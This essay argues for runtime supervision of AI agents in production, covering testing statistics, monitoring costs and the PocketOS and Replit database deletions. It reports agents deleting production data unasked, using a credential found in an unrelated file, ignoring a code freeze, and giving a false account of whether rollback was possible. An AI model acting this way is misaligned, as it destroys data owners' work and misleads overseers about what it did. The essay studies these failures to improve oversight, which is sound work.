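# The case for runtime supervision of autonomous AI agents in production systems

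## What agents do in production and what testing can show about them

Runtime supervision means noticing, explaining, stopping and repairing failures in a computer system while people are using it. Engineers have long done this for websites, payment systems and telephone networks, but AI agents are newer. An agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls other programs to reach a goal, often with nobody watching each step. Companies test agents before customers use them, and they also test the software that agents write. The case for runtime supervision starts with the limits of those tests. A few thousand trial runs will usually expose the common failures, but real use can bring tens of thousands of tasks a day, enough for rare failures to occur daily.

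### The agent and the software it leaves running

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it in a loop with tools. A surrounding program sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer, the program reaches a limit on time or money, or a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that company's models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The sequence of steps in one run is the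 agent's trajectory.

Agents are awkward to test because nobody writes their sequence of actions in advance. A conventional refund program follows branches that a programmer wrote. An agent told to sort out a refund might look up the order, find that a database script is broken and start repairing it, which could be helpful or disastrous.

Production means the live systems and data that real users depend on, as opposed to test copies, which an agent can damage without affecting users. Agents already work in production. Anthropic categorized 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) from the API that other companies' programs use to access its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and one group of calls deployed bug fixes and patches to production web applications.

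An agent of that kind can cause harm during its run or after it ends. Suppose a shop asks it to speed up a slow checkout page. The agent might delete a table of orders while it works. That failure happens in seconds or minutes, and the evidence is in the trajectory. Or the agent might finish without incident and pass every test, but leave behind code that rounds a tax amount wrongly for orders in one currency. The software then overcharges customers for weeks, although the trajectory looks fine, and stopping the agent can't help because its run is already over.

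So the agent and the software it produces need separate supervision. For the agent, supervisors read the record of its steps, and they can end its process or take away its passwords. For the software, they check error rates, complaints and accounts, and they can perform a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier working state. They can also limit the damage in advance with a canary release, giving the new version to a small share of users first and comparing its behaviour with the old one. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run agents reliably, gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A finished build does not count as success, since the project may still contain bugs or lack functions that the user asked for.

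### Detecting, diagnosing, intervening and recovering

A person or program supervising an agent at runtime has four jobs: to detect that a failure is under way, diagnose its cause, intervene to stop it and recover what it damaged. In the tax example, an accountant might detect the failure by querying odd totals. Diagnosis would mean tracing the totals to the rounding code, intervention would mean taking that code out of service, and recovery would mean issuing refunds. Wang and colleagues divide the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution, with resolution covering both stopping the failure and repairing the damage. It seems better to separate these two because a team can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, an engineer may halt an agent within seconds but be unable to restore the lost data because nobody kept a backup.

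There is a similar gap between seeing a failure and acting on it. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026), a position paper, argues that many of the most damaging agent failures arise after a run has begun, when the model's working memory overflows, its reasoning drifts off the task or one bad tool result leads to another. Most tools for monitoring agents store records for people to read afterwards. Cruz notes that once an agent has reached a state from which it cannot recover, a log can help explain the failure but cannot undo it. The paper therefore proposes a layer of software that can change what the agent does during the run. It argues from design rather than measured results, but the distinction between recording and intervening holds without them, because a company that records everything its agents do may still have no way to interrupt one.

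Detection takes two forms. The first is to monitor signals chosen in advance, such as the share of requests that end in an error, and raise an alert when one crosses a threshold. This works for failures that people expected. The second is to record enough about each run to answer questions that nobody had thought of beforehand. Suppose a security team learns on Friday that an outside address is malicious and wants to know whether any agent has sent customer data there since Monday. An error-rate alarm can't show this, but traces can if they record the linked, time-stamped steps of each run with their inputs, tool calls and results. Engineers often call the ability to answer such questions observability.

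The usual signs that a system is working are less reliable for agents. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out that a system built on a learned model can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality or safety of those responses gets worse. An agent can also reach a correct final answer through an unsafe action or after repeated, needless tool calls, which a monitor that checks only the final answer will miss.

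Recording also has gaps. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it has no reliable way to join separate requests from its other customers' agents into sessions, so it sees only single actions from those agents. A supplier in that position might notice one suspicious command but would struggle to notice a harmful plan made up of forty ordinary ones.

### How long agents work alone

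The most recent figures on how much agents do by themselves come from OpenAI and concern its own research staff. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents finished 46% of tasks in that range without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents finished 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users, which is the kind of work that ends up in production.

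In Anthropic's data from early 2026, the median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Only the very longest turns had grown. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

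METR, a research institute in Berkeley, keeps a running scoreboard called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model should complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

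A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can be left unattended, because the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* instead estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work inside AI companies. The estimate is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate these lengths 41-fold for Google and 33-fold for OpenAI. The adjustment involves guesswork, and research inside an AI company is not typical office work. Still, the figures suggest that companies give agents tasks of several hours well before agents can finish most of them without help.

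### The argument in premises

The argument for runtime supervision rests on three claims:

- Agents take more steps than before without a person watching.
- Tests sample only some of the conditions that an agent, or the software it writes, will meet in use.
- Once a failure has started, harm usually grows until someone stops it.

If all of these premises hold, some failures will first appear in production, some of those will start while nobody is watching, and the damage will depend partly on how soon somebody finds out. Whoever runs the agent therefore needs a way to detect failures and stop the agent. The premises do not show that any particular monitor detects the failures that matter, that it is worth its cost, or that a person should approve each action. Testing is still useful, because a failure that occurs in one run in ten will almost certainly appear within fifty test runs, and finding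 it there is far cheaper than finding it among customers.

People with different interests make this argument. Among AI developers, Anthropic calls monitoring after deployment essential and says that testing before deployment could not have revealed many of its findings, and OpenAI has said that no fixed test suite is enough for its long-running models. Both companies sell agents, so they gain when customers feel safe leaving agents alone. Academic engineers such as Naveed and colleagues reach the same conclusion from older experience with machine learning, where input data change after release and the systems that feed a model break. Companies that sell monitoring also make the argument. AppSignal, whose products track errors and detect anomalies, published Lukić's (2026) *Why AI-Generated Code Needs Monitoring More Than Handwritten Code* on its blog. Lukić argues that AI tools let people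 ship applications faster than they can understand them, so when something breaks, they face an incident in a codebase they do not know.

AppSignal earns money if readers agree. Its point may still be right, and anyone who has inherited a stranger's code will recognise it. But a vendor would have little reason to publish a trial in which its product missed half the failures. Readers can check the premises for themselves, so the commercial interest is less of a concern there than in the step from "supervision is necessary" to "this tool provides it".

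### What a clean test result shows

Simple mathematics supports the premise about testing. Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that n independent test runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before a spotless record would be surprising, we set this chance to 5%, the conventional threshold. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

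With 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the agent handles 50,000 tasks a day in production, the test result is compatible with up to 50 failures a day. The true rate may be zero, but an agent that fails on average once in 3,000 tasks has a 37% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would then fail about 17 times a day in production. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the company would need 150,000 clean runs, three times its daily production volume.

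All this assumes that the test runs are independent, that they resemble production, that the scoring catches every failure and that nothing changes afterwards. Production breaks each assumption, and mostly in the direction of false comfort:

- Test sets often repeat themselves. If the 3,000 runs are ten variations on each of 300 scenarios, and an agent that passes one variation always passes the others, then the real sample is 300 and the ceiling rises to 500 failures a day.
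- If the scoring program notices only half of the failures, the ceiling doubles, from 50 a day to 100.
- If one production task in ten is of a kind that the test set lacks, 5,000 tasks a day fall outside the calculation altogether. More clean runs on the old test set do nothing for them.

METR's tasks are among the most careful available, but they differ from real work in well-documented ways. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique by Witkin, quotes a list of these differences from METR's own researchers. A program scores every task automatically, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No other agents take part, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that real workplace tasks are connected to other tasks, that goals shift along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. These simplifications may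 be tolerable for measuring the progress of models, but they leave out much of what causes damage in production, above all mistakes with serious consequences.

Conditions also change after testing ends. Naveed and colleagues list changing data, failing upstream systems and updates that interact in unexpected ways. Such causes make many tasks fail together rather than at random. If a currency service breaks, every task that needs a currency rate goes wrong from that moment, and a bound on the failure rate from last month's tests no longer applies.

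### Failure over many steps

Longer runs are more likely to fail because each step is another chance to go wrong. If every step fails with probability q, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the run, then a run of k steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 0.01%, or one step in 10,000, a run of 50 steps fails about 0.5% of the time, one of 500 steps about 5%, and one of 5,000 steps about 39%. To keep the failure rate of 500-step runs to 1%, the agent could fail on only about one step in 50,000.

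The independence assumption can only slightly underestimate the share of bad runs. With 500 steps and an average failure rate of 0.01% per step, at most 5% of runs can go bad, however the steps depend on each other, and assuming independence gives a figure close to that maximum. When errors cluster, fewer runs go bad, but each bad run contains more errors.

The figure can be well above 5% if the failure rate climbs during the run, and there are reasons to expect this. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Wang and colleagues describe how many agent programs deal with this limit by dropping the oldest part of the record, which may hold important instructions, and how models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text even when it fits. If the failure rate per step rises steadily from 0.01% to 0.1% over 500 steps, about 24% of runs fail, and a test set of short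 tasks would not reveal the increase.

On the other hand, agents often notice their own mistakes, as when a command returns an error and the model tries another. If an agent repairs nine slips out of ten before they do any harm, the 5% falls to about 0.5%. The formula is therefore better at showing how risk scales with length than at predicting a given agent's failure rate. Estimating that rate requires looking at real runs.

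### Harm before containment

The remaining premise, that harm grows until someone stops it, also has a simple form:

harm before containment = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a faulty agent writes wrong delivery addresses into 20 orders a minute. An alert reaches an engineer after 30 minutes, she takes 10 minutes to decide that the agent is at fault, and cutting off its access takes another 5. By then 900 orders are wrong. If detection took 5 minutes instead of 30, the number would drop to 400. Even instant detection would leave 300 wrong orders, because deciding and cutting off access would still take 15 minutes. Naveed and colleagues found that existing tools largely automate observing, detecting and reporting problems, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. Spending money on faster alerts may therefore help little if it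 still takes people a long time to investigate them.

Slow failures can do more harm than fast ones. If the agent's leftover tax code overcharges two customers an hour and nobody notices for six weeks, the result is 2,016 wrong charges, more than twice the damage of the runaway agent.

The formula assumes that harm accrues at a constant rate. If other programs copy the wrong addresses and act on them, the rate rises, and each further minute does more harm than the last. Sometimes harm levels off, for instance when the agent has already spoiled every order it can reach. In both cases, calculating the total harm means adding up the changing rate over time instead of multiplying one rate by the duration. Delay still matters, but its effect depends on when it occurs.

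The formula doesn't work for a single irreversible act. When an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, or deletes the only copy of a database, all the harm is done immediately. Shorter times to detect, decide and stop may prevent a second such act, but they cannot undo the first. Safeguards therefore have to be in place beforehand. Least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, may prevent the agent from performing the act. A person or an automated reviewer may refuse to allow it, and a backup can make a deletion reversible.

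Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer, so reacting quickly can still help with most actions. But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls, and at the same rate a run of 500 calls would contain four on average. The estimate also relies on Claude's reading of isolated calls, some of which were probably simulations, and it doesn't measure how bad each irreversible action was.

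### Whether better agents need less supervision

One objection is that these problems are temporary because agents are getting better. On this view, failures will become rare and supervision can be phased out, as lift operators were.

The objection is right about the number of failures only if the failure rate falls faster than the number of tasks grows, because the number of failures is the number of tasks times the failure rate. If a company's agents do 50,000 tasks a day with a failure rate of 0.02%, they fail 10 times a day. If the company then gives them 500,000 tasks a day and the failure rate halves to 0.01%, they fail 50 times a day. The rate would have to fall twentyfold, to 0.001%, to bring that down to 5.

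Nobody seems to have published figures for both reliability and volume of work for the same agents in production, but the OpenAI figures that TechRadar reports allow a rough comparison. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not finish on their own fell from 77% to 54%, a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in seven months. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose by 62% between September and October alone. If spending tracks the amount of work, volume is growing much faster than reliability. Both measures are imprecise, because a task in which a person stepped in is not necessarily a failure, and spending can rise because tasks get longer or models get more expensive.

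The size of each failure also matters. People give a more capable agent wider access and more important work, so harm could rise even as the number of failures falls. This is not certain, because a more capable agent might also avoid the worst mistakes first.

The evidence that would justify relaxing supervision has to come largely from supervision itself. By the rule of three, claiming that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks requires 300,000 runs without a failure. Few companies will run that many tests, but a production system handling 50,000 tasks a day reaches that number in six days, on the tasks that matter, provided that someone checks the outcomes. As agents improve, some forms of supervision could well become unnecessary, probably including asking a person about every routine command, but measuring how often the agent fails would be among the last that companies could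 drop.

### Whether the tools work and what they cost

Little published evidence would help a buyer judge whether a monitor works well. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. None covered a whole production system from incoming data to business result. The evidence on generative AI, which includes language models, came mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

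Even an evaluation in production can show less than it appears to. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026), a paper by a company author about the author's own framework, proposes a health score for agents and a forecast of that score eight hours ahead. It addresses a real problem, since a server can report success on every call while the content of its answers gets worse. The paper reports that 99.65% of 380,227 predictions over 15 days came within 10 points of the later score. But the score varied over a range of only 39 points, so predicting no change might have done nearly as well. The system also identified only two episodes of degradation in those 15 days, which is very little evidence for judging an early warning.

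Any assessment of a monitor should include the time spent checking false alarms, which are alerts about acceptable behaviour. The agent discussed earlier handles 50,000 tasks a day and fails at 50 of them. A monitor that catches 80% of those failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good runs would raise 40 correct alerts and about 500 false ones a day, so only one alert in thirteen or fourteen would be real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 45 hours of work every day. With the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 90 alerts a day, which one person could check in a working day.

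## A production database deleted in nine seconds

Even a monitor with no false alarms would be of little use if the damage were done before anyone could read the alert. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds with a single command. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but by then nobody there could undo it. Several ordinary precautions would have protected the data. The company that hosted the database already had some of them, but not on the route the agent took.

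### From a test task to a deleted database

Most of the details come from the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that he published on X the next day. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, which he describes as Anthropic's flagship model. In his account, events ran as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system.
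2. It hit a credential mismatch, which means roughly that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected.
3. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage area much like a disk, at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.
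5. The agent sent Railway one command, volumeDelete, with the volume's identification number. Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database. Railway kept its backups of the volume on the volume itself, so they went too.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Within ten minutes of the deletion, he had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer PocketOS clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

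### Where the accounts differ

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday, April 24, although reports disagree about the day. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page both give April 24, and Crane, writing on Saturday, put the deletion on the previous afternoon. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives Friday, April 25, but April 25 was a Saturday. ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put it on Saturday.

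Railway published its own version the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He disagrees with Crane about how Railway's tokens and backups worked.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token could be limited to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both men may be partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. If Crane's web addresses belonged to the production environment, a token limited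 to that environment might still have been able to delete its volume. Railway did offer finer permissions, but for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

Crane was right that the backups he could see disappeared with the volume, but he did not know that Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, although he does not say which copy Railway restored. He reports that the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

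The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in its register of AI incidents, gives the length of the outage as 30 hours. Crane used that figure for how long he had gone, at the time of writing, without a clear answer from Railway about recovery. By then, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with three months of data missing. The missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane agrees.

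A repair that took half an hour began about two days late. Neither side explains the delay well. Crane's timeline is hard to follow here because he quotes a reply from Cooper but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Perhaps Railway's staff, like Crane, saw an interface in which the backups seemed to be gone.

Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery. VibecodedThis, a website about AI coding, notes that Cursor has a confirmation mode for sensitive actions and that nobody has said publicly whether PocketOS had switched it on. Either this safeguard was on and failed, or it was off and PocketOS was relying on the model's judgement and on written rules.

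### What could have changed the outcome

An alert after the command would have changed very little. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, reports that Crane watched the agent delete the data and could do nothing. Crane's own post does not mention this, but nine seconds is in any case too short for a person to understand such a command and stop it. Railway's API also offered no way to cancel a deletion once it had begun. Almost all the harm came from one act, which is the case that the harm-before-containment formula does not cover.

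Other deletions leave more time to intervene. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady pace, a program that stopped it after ten seconds would have saved about nine-tenths of the files, though a person would still have been too slow.

At PocketOS, the last useful moment for a monitor to intervene was when the agent searched for the token. The agent was working on a staging task but opened an unrelated file and took a credential from it, which is suspicious regardless of what the agent did next. A monitor could have detected that pattern and paused the agent until a person had reviewed it. An alert alone would probably not have been enough, because the deletion may have followed the search within seconds, though Crane does not give the interval. Coding agents routinely open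 configuration files for good reasons, and these files often contain credentials, so a crude version of this monitor would raise many false alarms. A better one might ignore the reading and react when a command to delete storage used a token created for web addresses.

It would have been simpler to keep the token out of reach by running the agent in an isolated workspace that held only the files for the staging task. An agent that can search a disk has the permissions of every password it finds there, in addition to the deliberately granted permissions that people usually associate with least privilege. When critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS, the Australian professional body for computing. This is a weak defence, but it describes the risk accurately. If the token had been limited to managing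 web addresses, it would have been harmless even after the agent found it.

Crane also wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the name of the volume, doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent can supply the name. His other suggestions, a text message or an email to a person, would work if the agent cannot read the messages. But they fit awkwardly into an API, which exists so that programs can run without a person present. An automated reviewer, a second model that checks the command before it runs, would avoid this problem but could make mistakes.

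Delayed deletion avoids most of these problems. The system marks the data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed period, during which the owner can restore it. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after customers deleted them through its dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems. In the help-forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, a reply on Railway's behalf explains that the API command the agent used had no such grace period. Railway has since added one and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

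With that delay in place, Crane, who raised the alarm within ten minutes, would have had 48 hours to reverse the command. PocketOS might still have been offline for a while, but it would not have lost any bookings. The delay also works without anyone predicting why an agent might delete a volume or where it would find a token. It only has to cover every route to the deletion, and Railway's delay had missed one.

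Separate backups protect against even more failures, including a fault in the delay itself, as long as no single credential can delete both the data and the backups. PocketOS eventually recovered its data from Railway's offsite copies, or at least could have, but it had not known about them and so could not have planned its recovery around them.

### The Replit deletion nine months earlier

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose customers build applications by describing them in ordinary language, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been trying out the product. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent ran commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190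 companies.

The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, it wrote that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. (A Fast Company article quoted on a Spanish blog, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery instead, but no account suggests that the data stayed lost.)

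*Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had described the rollback feature two months earlier on the blog of Neon, the company whose database technology the feature used. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory guide also listed database changes among those a rollback reverses. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, later pointed out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That is a simpler explanation than a deliberate lie for the agent's claim that the data had gone for good. A language model without the relevant facts will often produce a confident answer, and this one fitted the conversation.

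The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and started over, he would have lost data he could have recovered with a few clicks. Crane faced a similar risk when the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface. After an agent destroys data, the owner should check the backup system for copies or ask the people who run it, and treat the agent's answer as a guess.

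The Replit agent was working on an application under development, and it did not need to find a password to reach the live data because Replit had not separated the development and production databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Within days Replit began separating the two databases automatically and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and for most applications the agent can view production data only through a read-only copy.

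### Why a written rule is not a limit

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation with the agent. Crane had put explicit safety rules in his project's settings, and Cursor adds its own. All of these reach the model as text, which only changes how likely it is to produce a given output. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". If the model still outputs a forbidden command, the surrounding program runs it unless someone has built a check to stop it.

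An enforced limit operates outside the model. When Replit's agent reads production data through a read-only copy, the database rejects any attempt to delete a record, regardless of what the model has read or written.

Written rules can still make failures much rarer, but with enough tasks a day, some will happen anyway. That may be tolerable if they break a test system, but not if they delete the customer database.

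Prisma, a company that makes database tools, has moved from relying on the model's discretion towards restricting what agents can do with its tools. Its written guidance prohibits agents from resetting a database or deleting data without explicit confirmation from a person, except in a throwaway database made for the task. Since August 2025, its command-line tool has also tried to detect when an agent is using it, and it enforces a version of this rule. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, then announced that the company's next major version would have no reset command, because agents kept wiping production databases. Even so, an agent with a database password that permits deletion could bypass Prisma's tool and send the command straight to the database, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's dashboard.

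A written rule such as "do nothing destructive" covers routes that its author never imagined, but only if the model follows it. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but it works only on the routes where someone installed it, and it can contain faults. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict agents to planning. It seems sensible to use both, with written rules to reduce how often an agent tries something harmful and enforced limits to cap the damage when it does.

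### What the agent's "confession" can prove

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied with a fluent admission of guilt, which most of the press coverage quoted. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane treats this reply as the agent's testimony against itself.

The model's apology is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. As Live Science points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it, and agents tend to produce what will please the user. This conversation contained a list of rules, the deletion and an angry question, so an apology that went through the rules one by one was a likely continuation. The apology may be accurate about events the model could read in the session record, such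 as which command it had sent. But the model wrote its explanation afterwards, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the command.

One detail of the statement is doubtful, because the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, as written, did not apply to the deletion. The rule it quotes prohibits destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, though a sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it.

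The Replit agent's messages are another reason for caution. It too apologised at length, and Tom's Hardware quotes it as admitting that it had "panicked" and destroyed all production data. In the same exchange it made the claim about rollback, which Lemkin could test and which was false. Nobody can test its claim that it panicked, and there is no obvious reason to trust that claim more than the one about rollback.

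The agent's trace would be better evidence, since it could show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation and what it read just before searching for a token. PocketOS has not published the trace. Without it, the claim that the agent mistook a production volume for a staging volume is a reasonable guess, and the agent's agreement adds little support.

### Whether this was an ordinary access-control failure

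Many engineers thought the AI's role mattered little. The Daily WTF, a website that collects software disasters, focused on the token's unrestricted permissions and asked why PocketOS had kept it with its code. A user in the Railway forum thread said that people who don't leave such a token in a random file should be fine. On this view, a tired engineer or a faulty script could have sent the same command with the same result, and the remedies have existed for decades.

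This is correct about the remedies. The changes that Railway and Replit made don't depend on understanding language models, and they would also protect customers from careless people. Railway would have deleted the volume just as fast for a person, so the agent was not the reason the deletion took only nine seconds.

The agent shortened the time before the command ran. A person with a login problem in a test system would have had to find the token, work out the right command and look up the volume's number. In that time, most people would question whether deleting a volume was a sensible way to fix a login, or would ask a colleague. Software that runs commands as quickly as it generates them removes most of those chances to reconsider.

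The agent's improvised route matters more. Railway had put its 48-hour delay on the dashboard, where it expected people to delete things, but not on an older API command meant for scripts. That was defensible as long as somebody had written each script in advance and knew what it would delete. The PocketOS agent instead chose its commands during the run, combining a forgotten token, the older command and a mistaken plan in a way no one at either company had considered. Crane made a similar point to ABC News, saying that every tool "is for a human in the loop".

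A person could have found the same combination by chance, but companies have long relied, often without noticing, on few people looking for it. An agent can search every file it can access on each task, so a neglected token that was a small risk for years becomes a larger one once agents work on the same machine.

For an agent that doesn't need access to production, good access control may well be nearly enough. It could have kept the PocketOS agent in staging, and it now keeps Replit's agent from changing most live databases. Someone still has to check that the barriers work, because Crane believed his were in place.

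Access control protects less when the agent's job is to change production data. An agent that repairs customer records needs permission to write to them, so it can't work from a read-only copy. Its owner can restrict it to certain tables, limit how many records it changes in an hour and keep backups it cannot alter or delete. But an agent that is allowed to correct an address can also enter a wrong one, and no token setting can block the wrong entries while allowing the right ones.

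## Code written faster than people can review it

Access settings can't filter out faulty code either, so companies have mostly relied on people to catch it. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the main version. Agents can now produce pull requests faster than colleagues can read them. Any fault that reviewers miss can be caught only while customers are using the software, if it is caught at all.

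### How much code AI writes

Estimates of the share of code written by AI range from under a fifth to about nine-tenths, depending on whose code researchers studied and what they counted. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions in over 30 million sets of changes on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The paper's first version appeared in June 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

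*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks instead for traces that AI tools leave in pull requests. Across 224 organisations that work on AI, 17% of pull requests had them by the end of the period. This is a minimum, since developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single company, where the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026.

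### One company's attempt to double its output

A study by He and colleagues used records from an unnamed company that sells software to other businesses. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools.

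Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each developer with the same developer's earlier months, and subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The basic model is:

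log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ · Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ · Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of pull requests that developer i submitted in month t, and α accounts for lasting differences between developers. Adopted equals one in months when the developer used an AI tool, Post equals one after the June announcement, and ε is the unexplained variation. The estimate for β₁ was 0.354, or about 42% more pull requests. Attributing this increase to AI assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was flat before they started using the tools, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

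Active developers submitted 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 they submitted in early 2025. It is less clear how much of this increase AI caused. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers only within the same calendar month, is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Pull requests also got larger over the period, with the median growing from 35 changed lines to 61.

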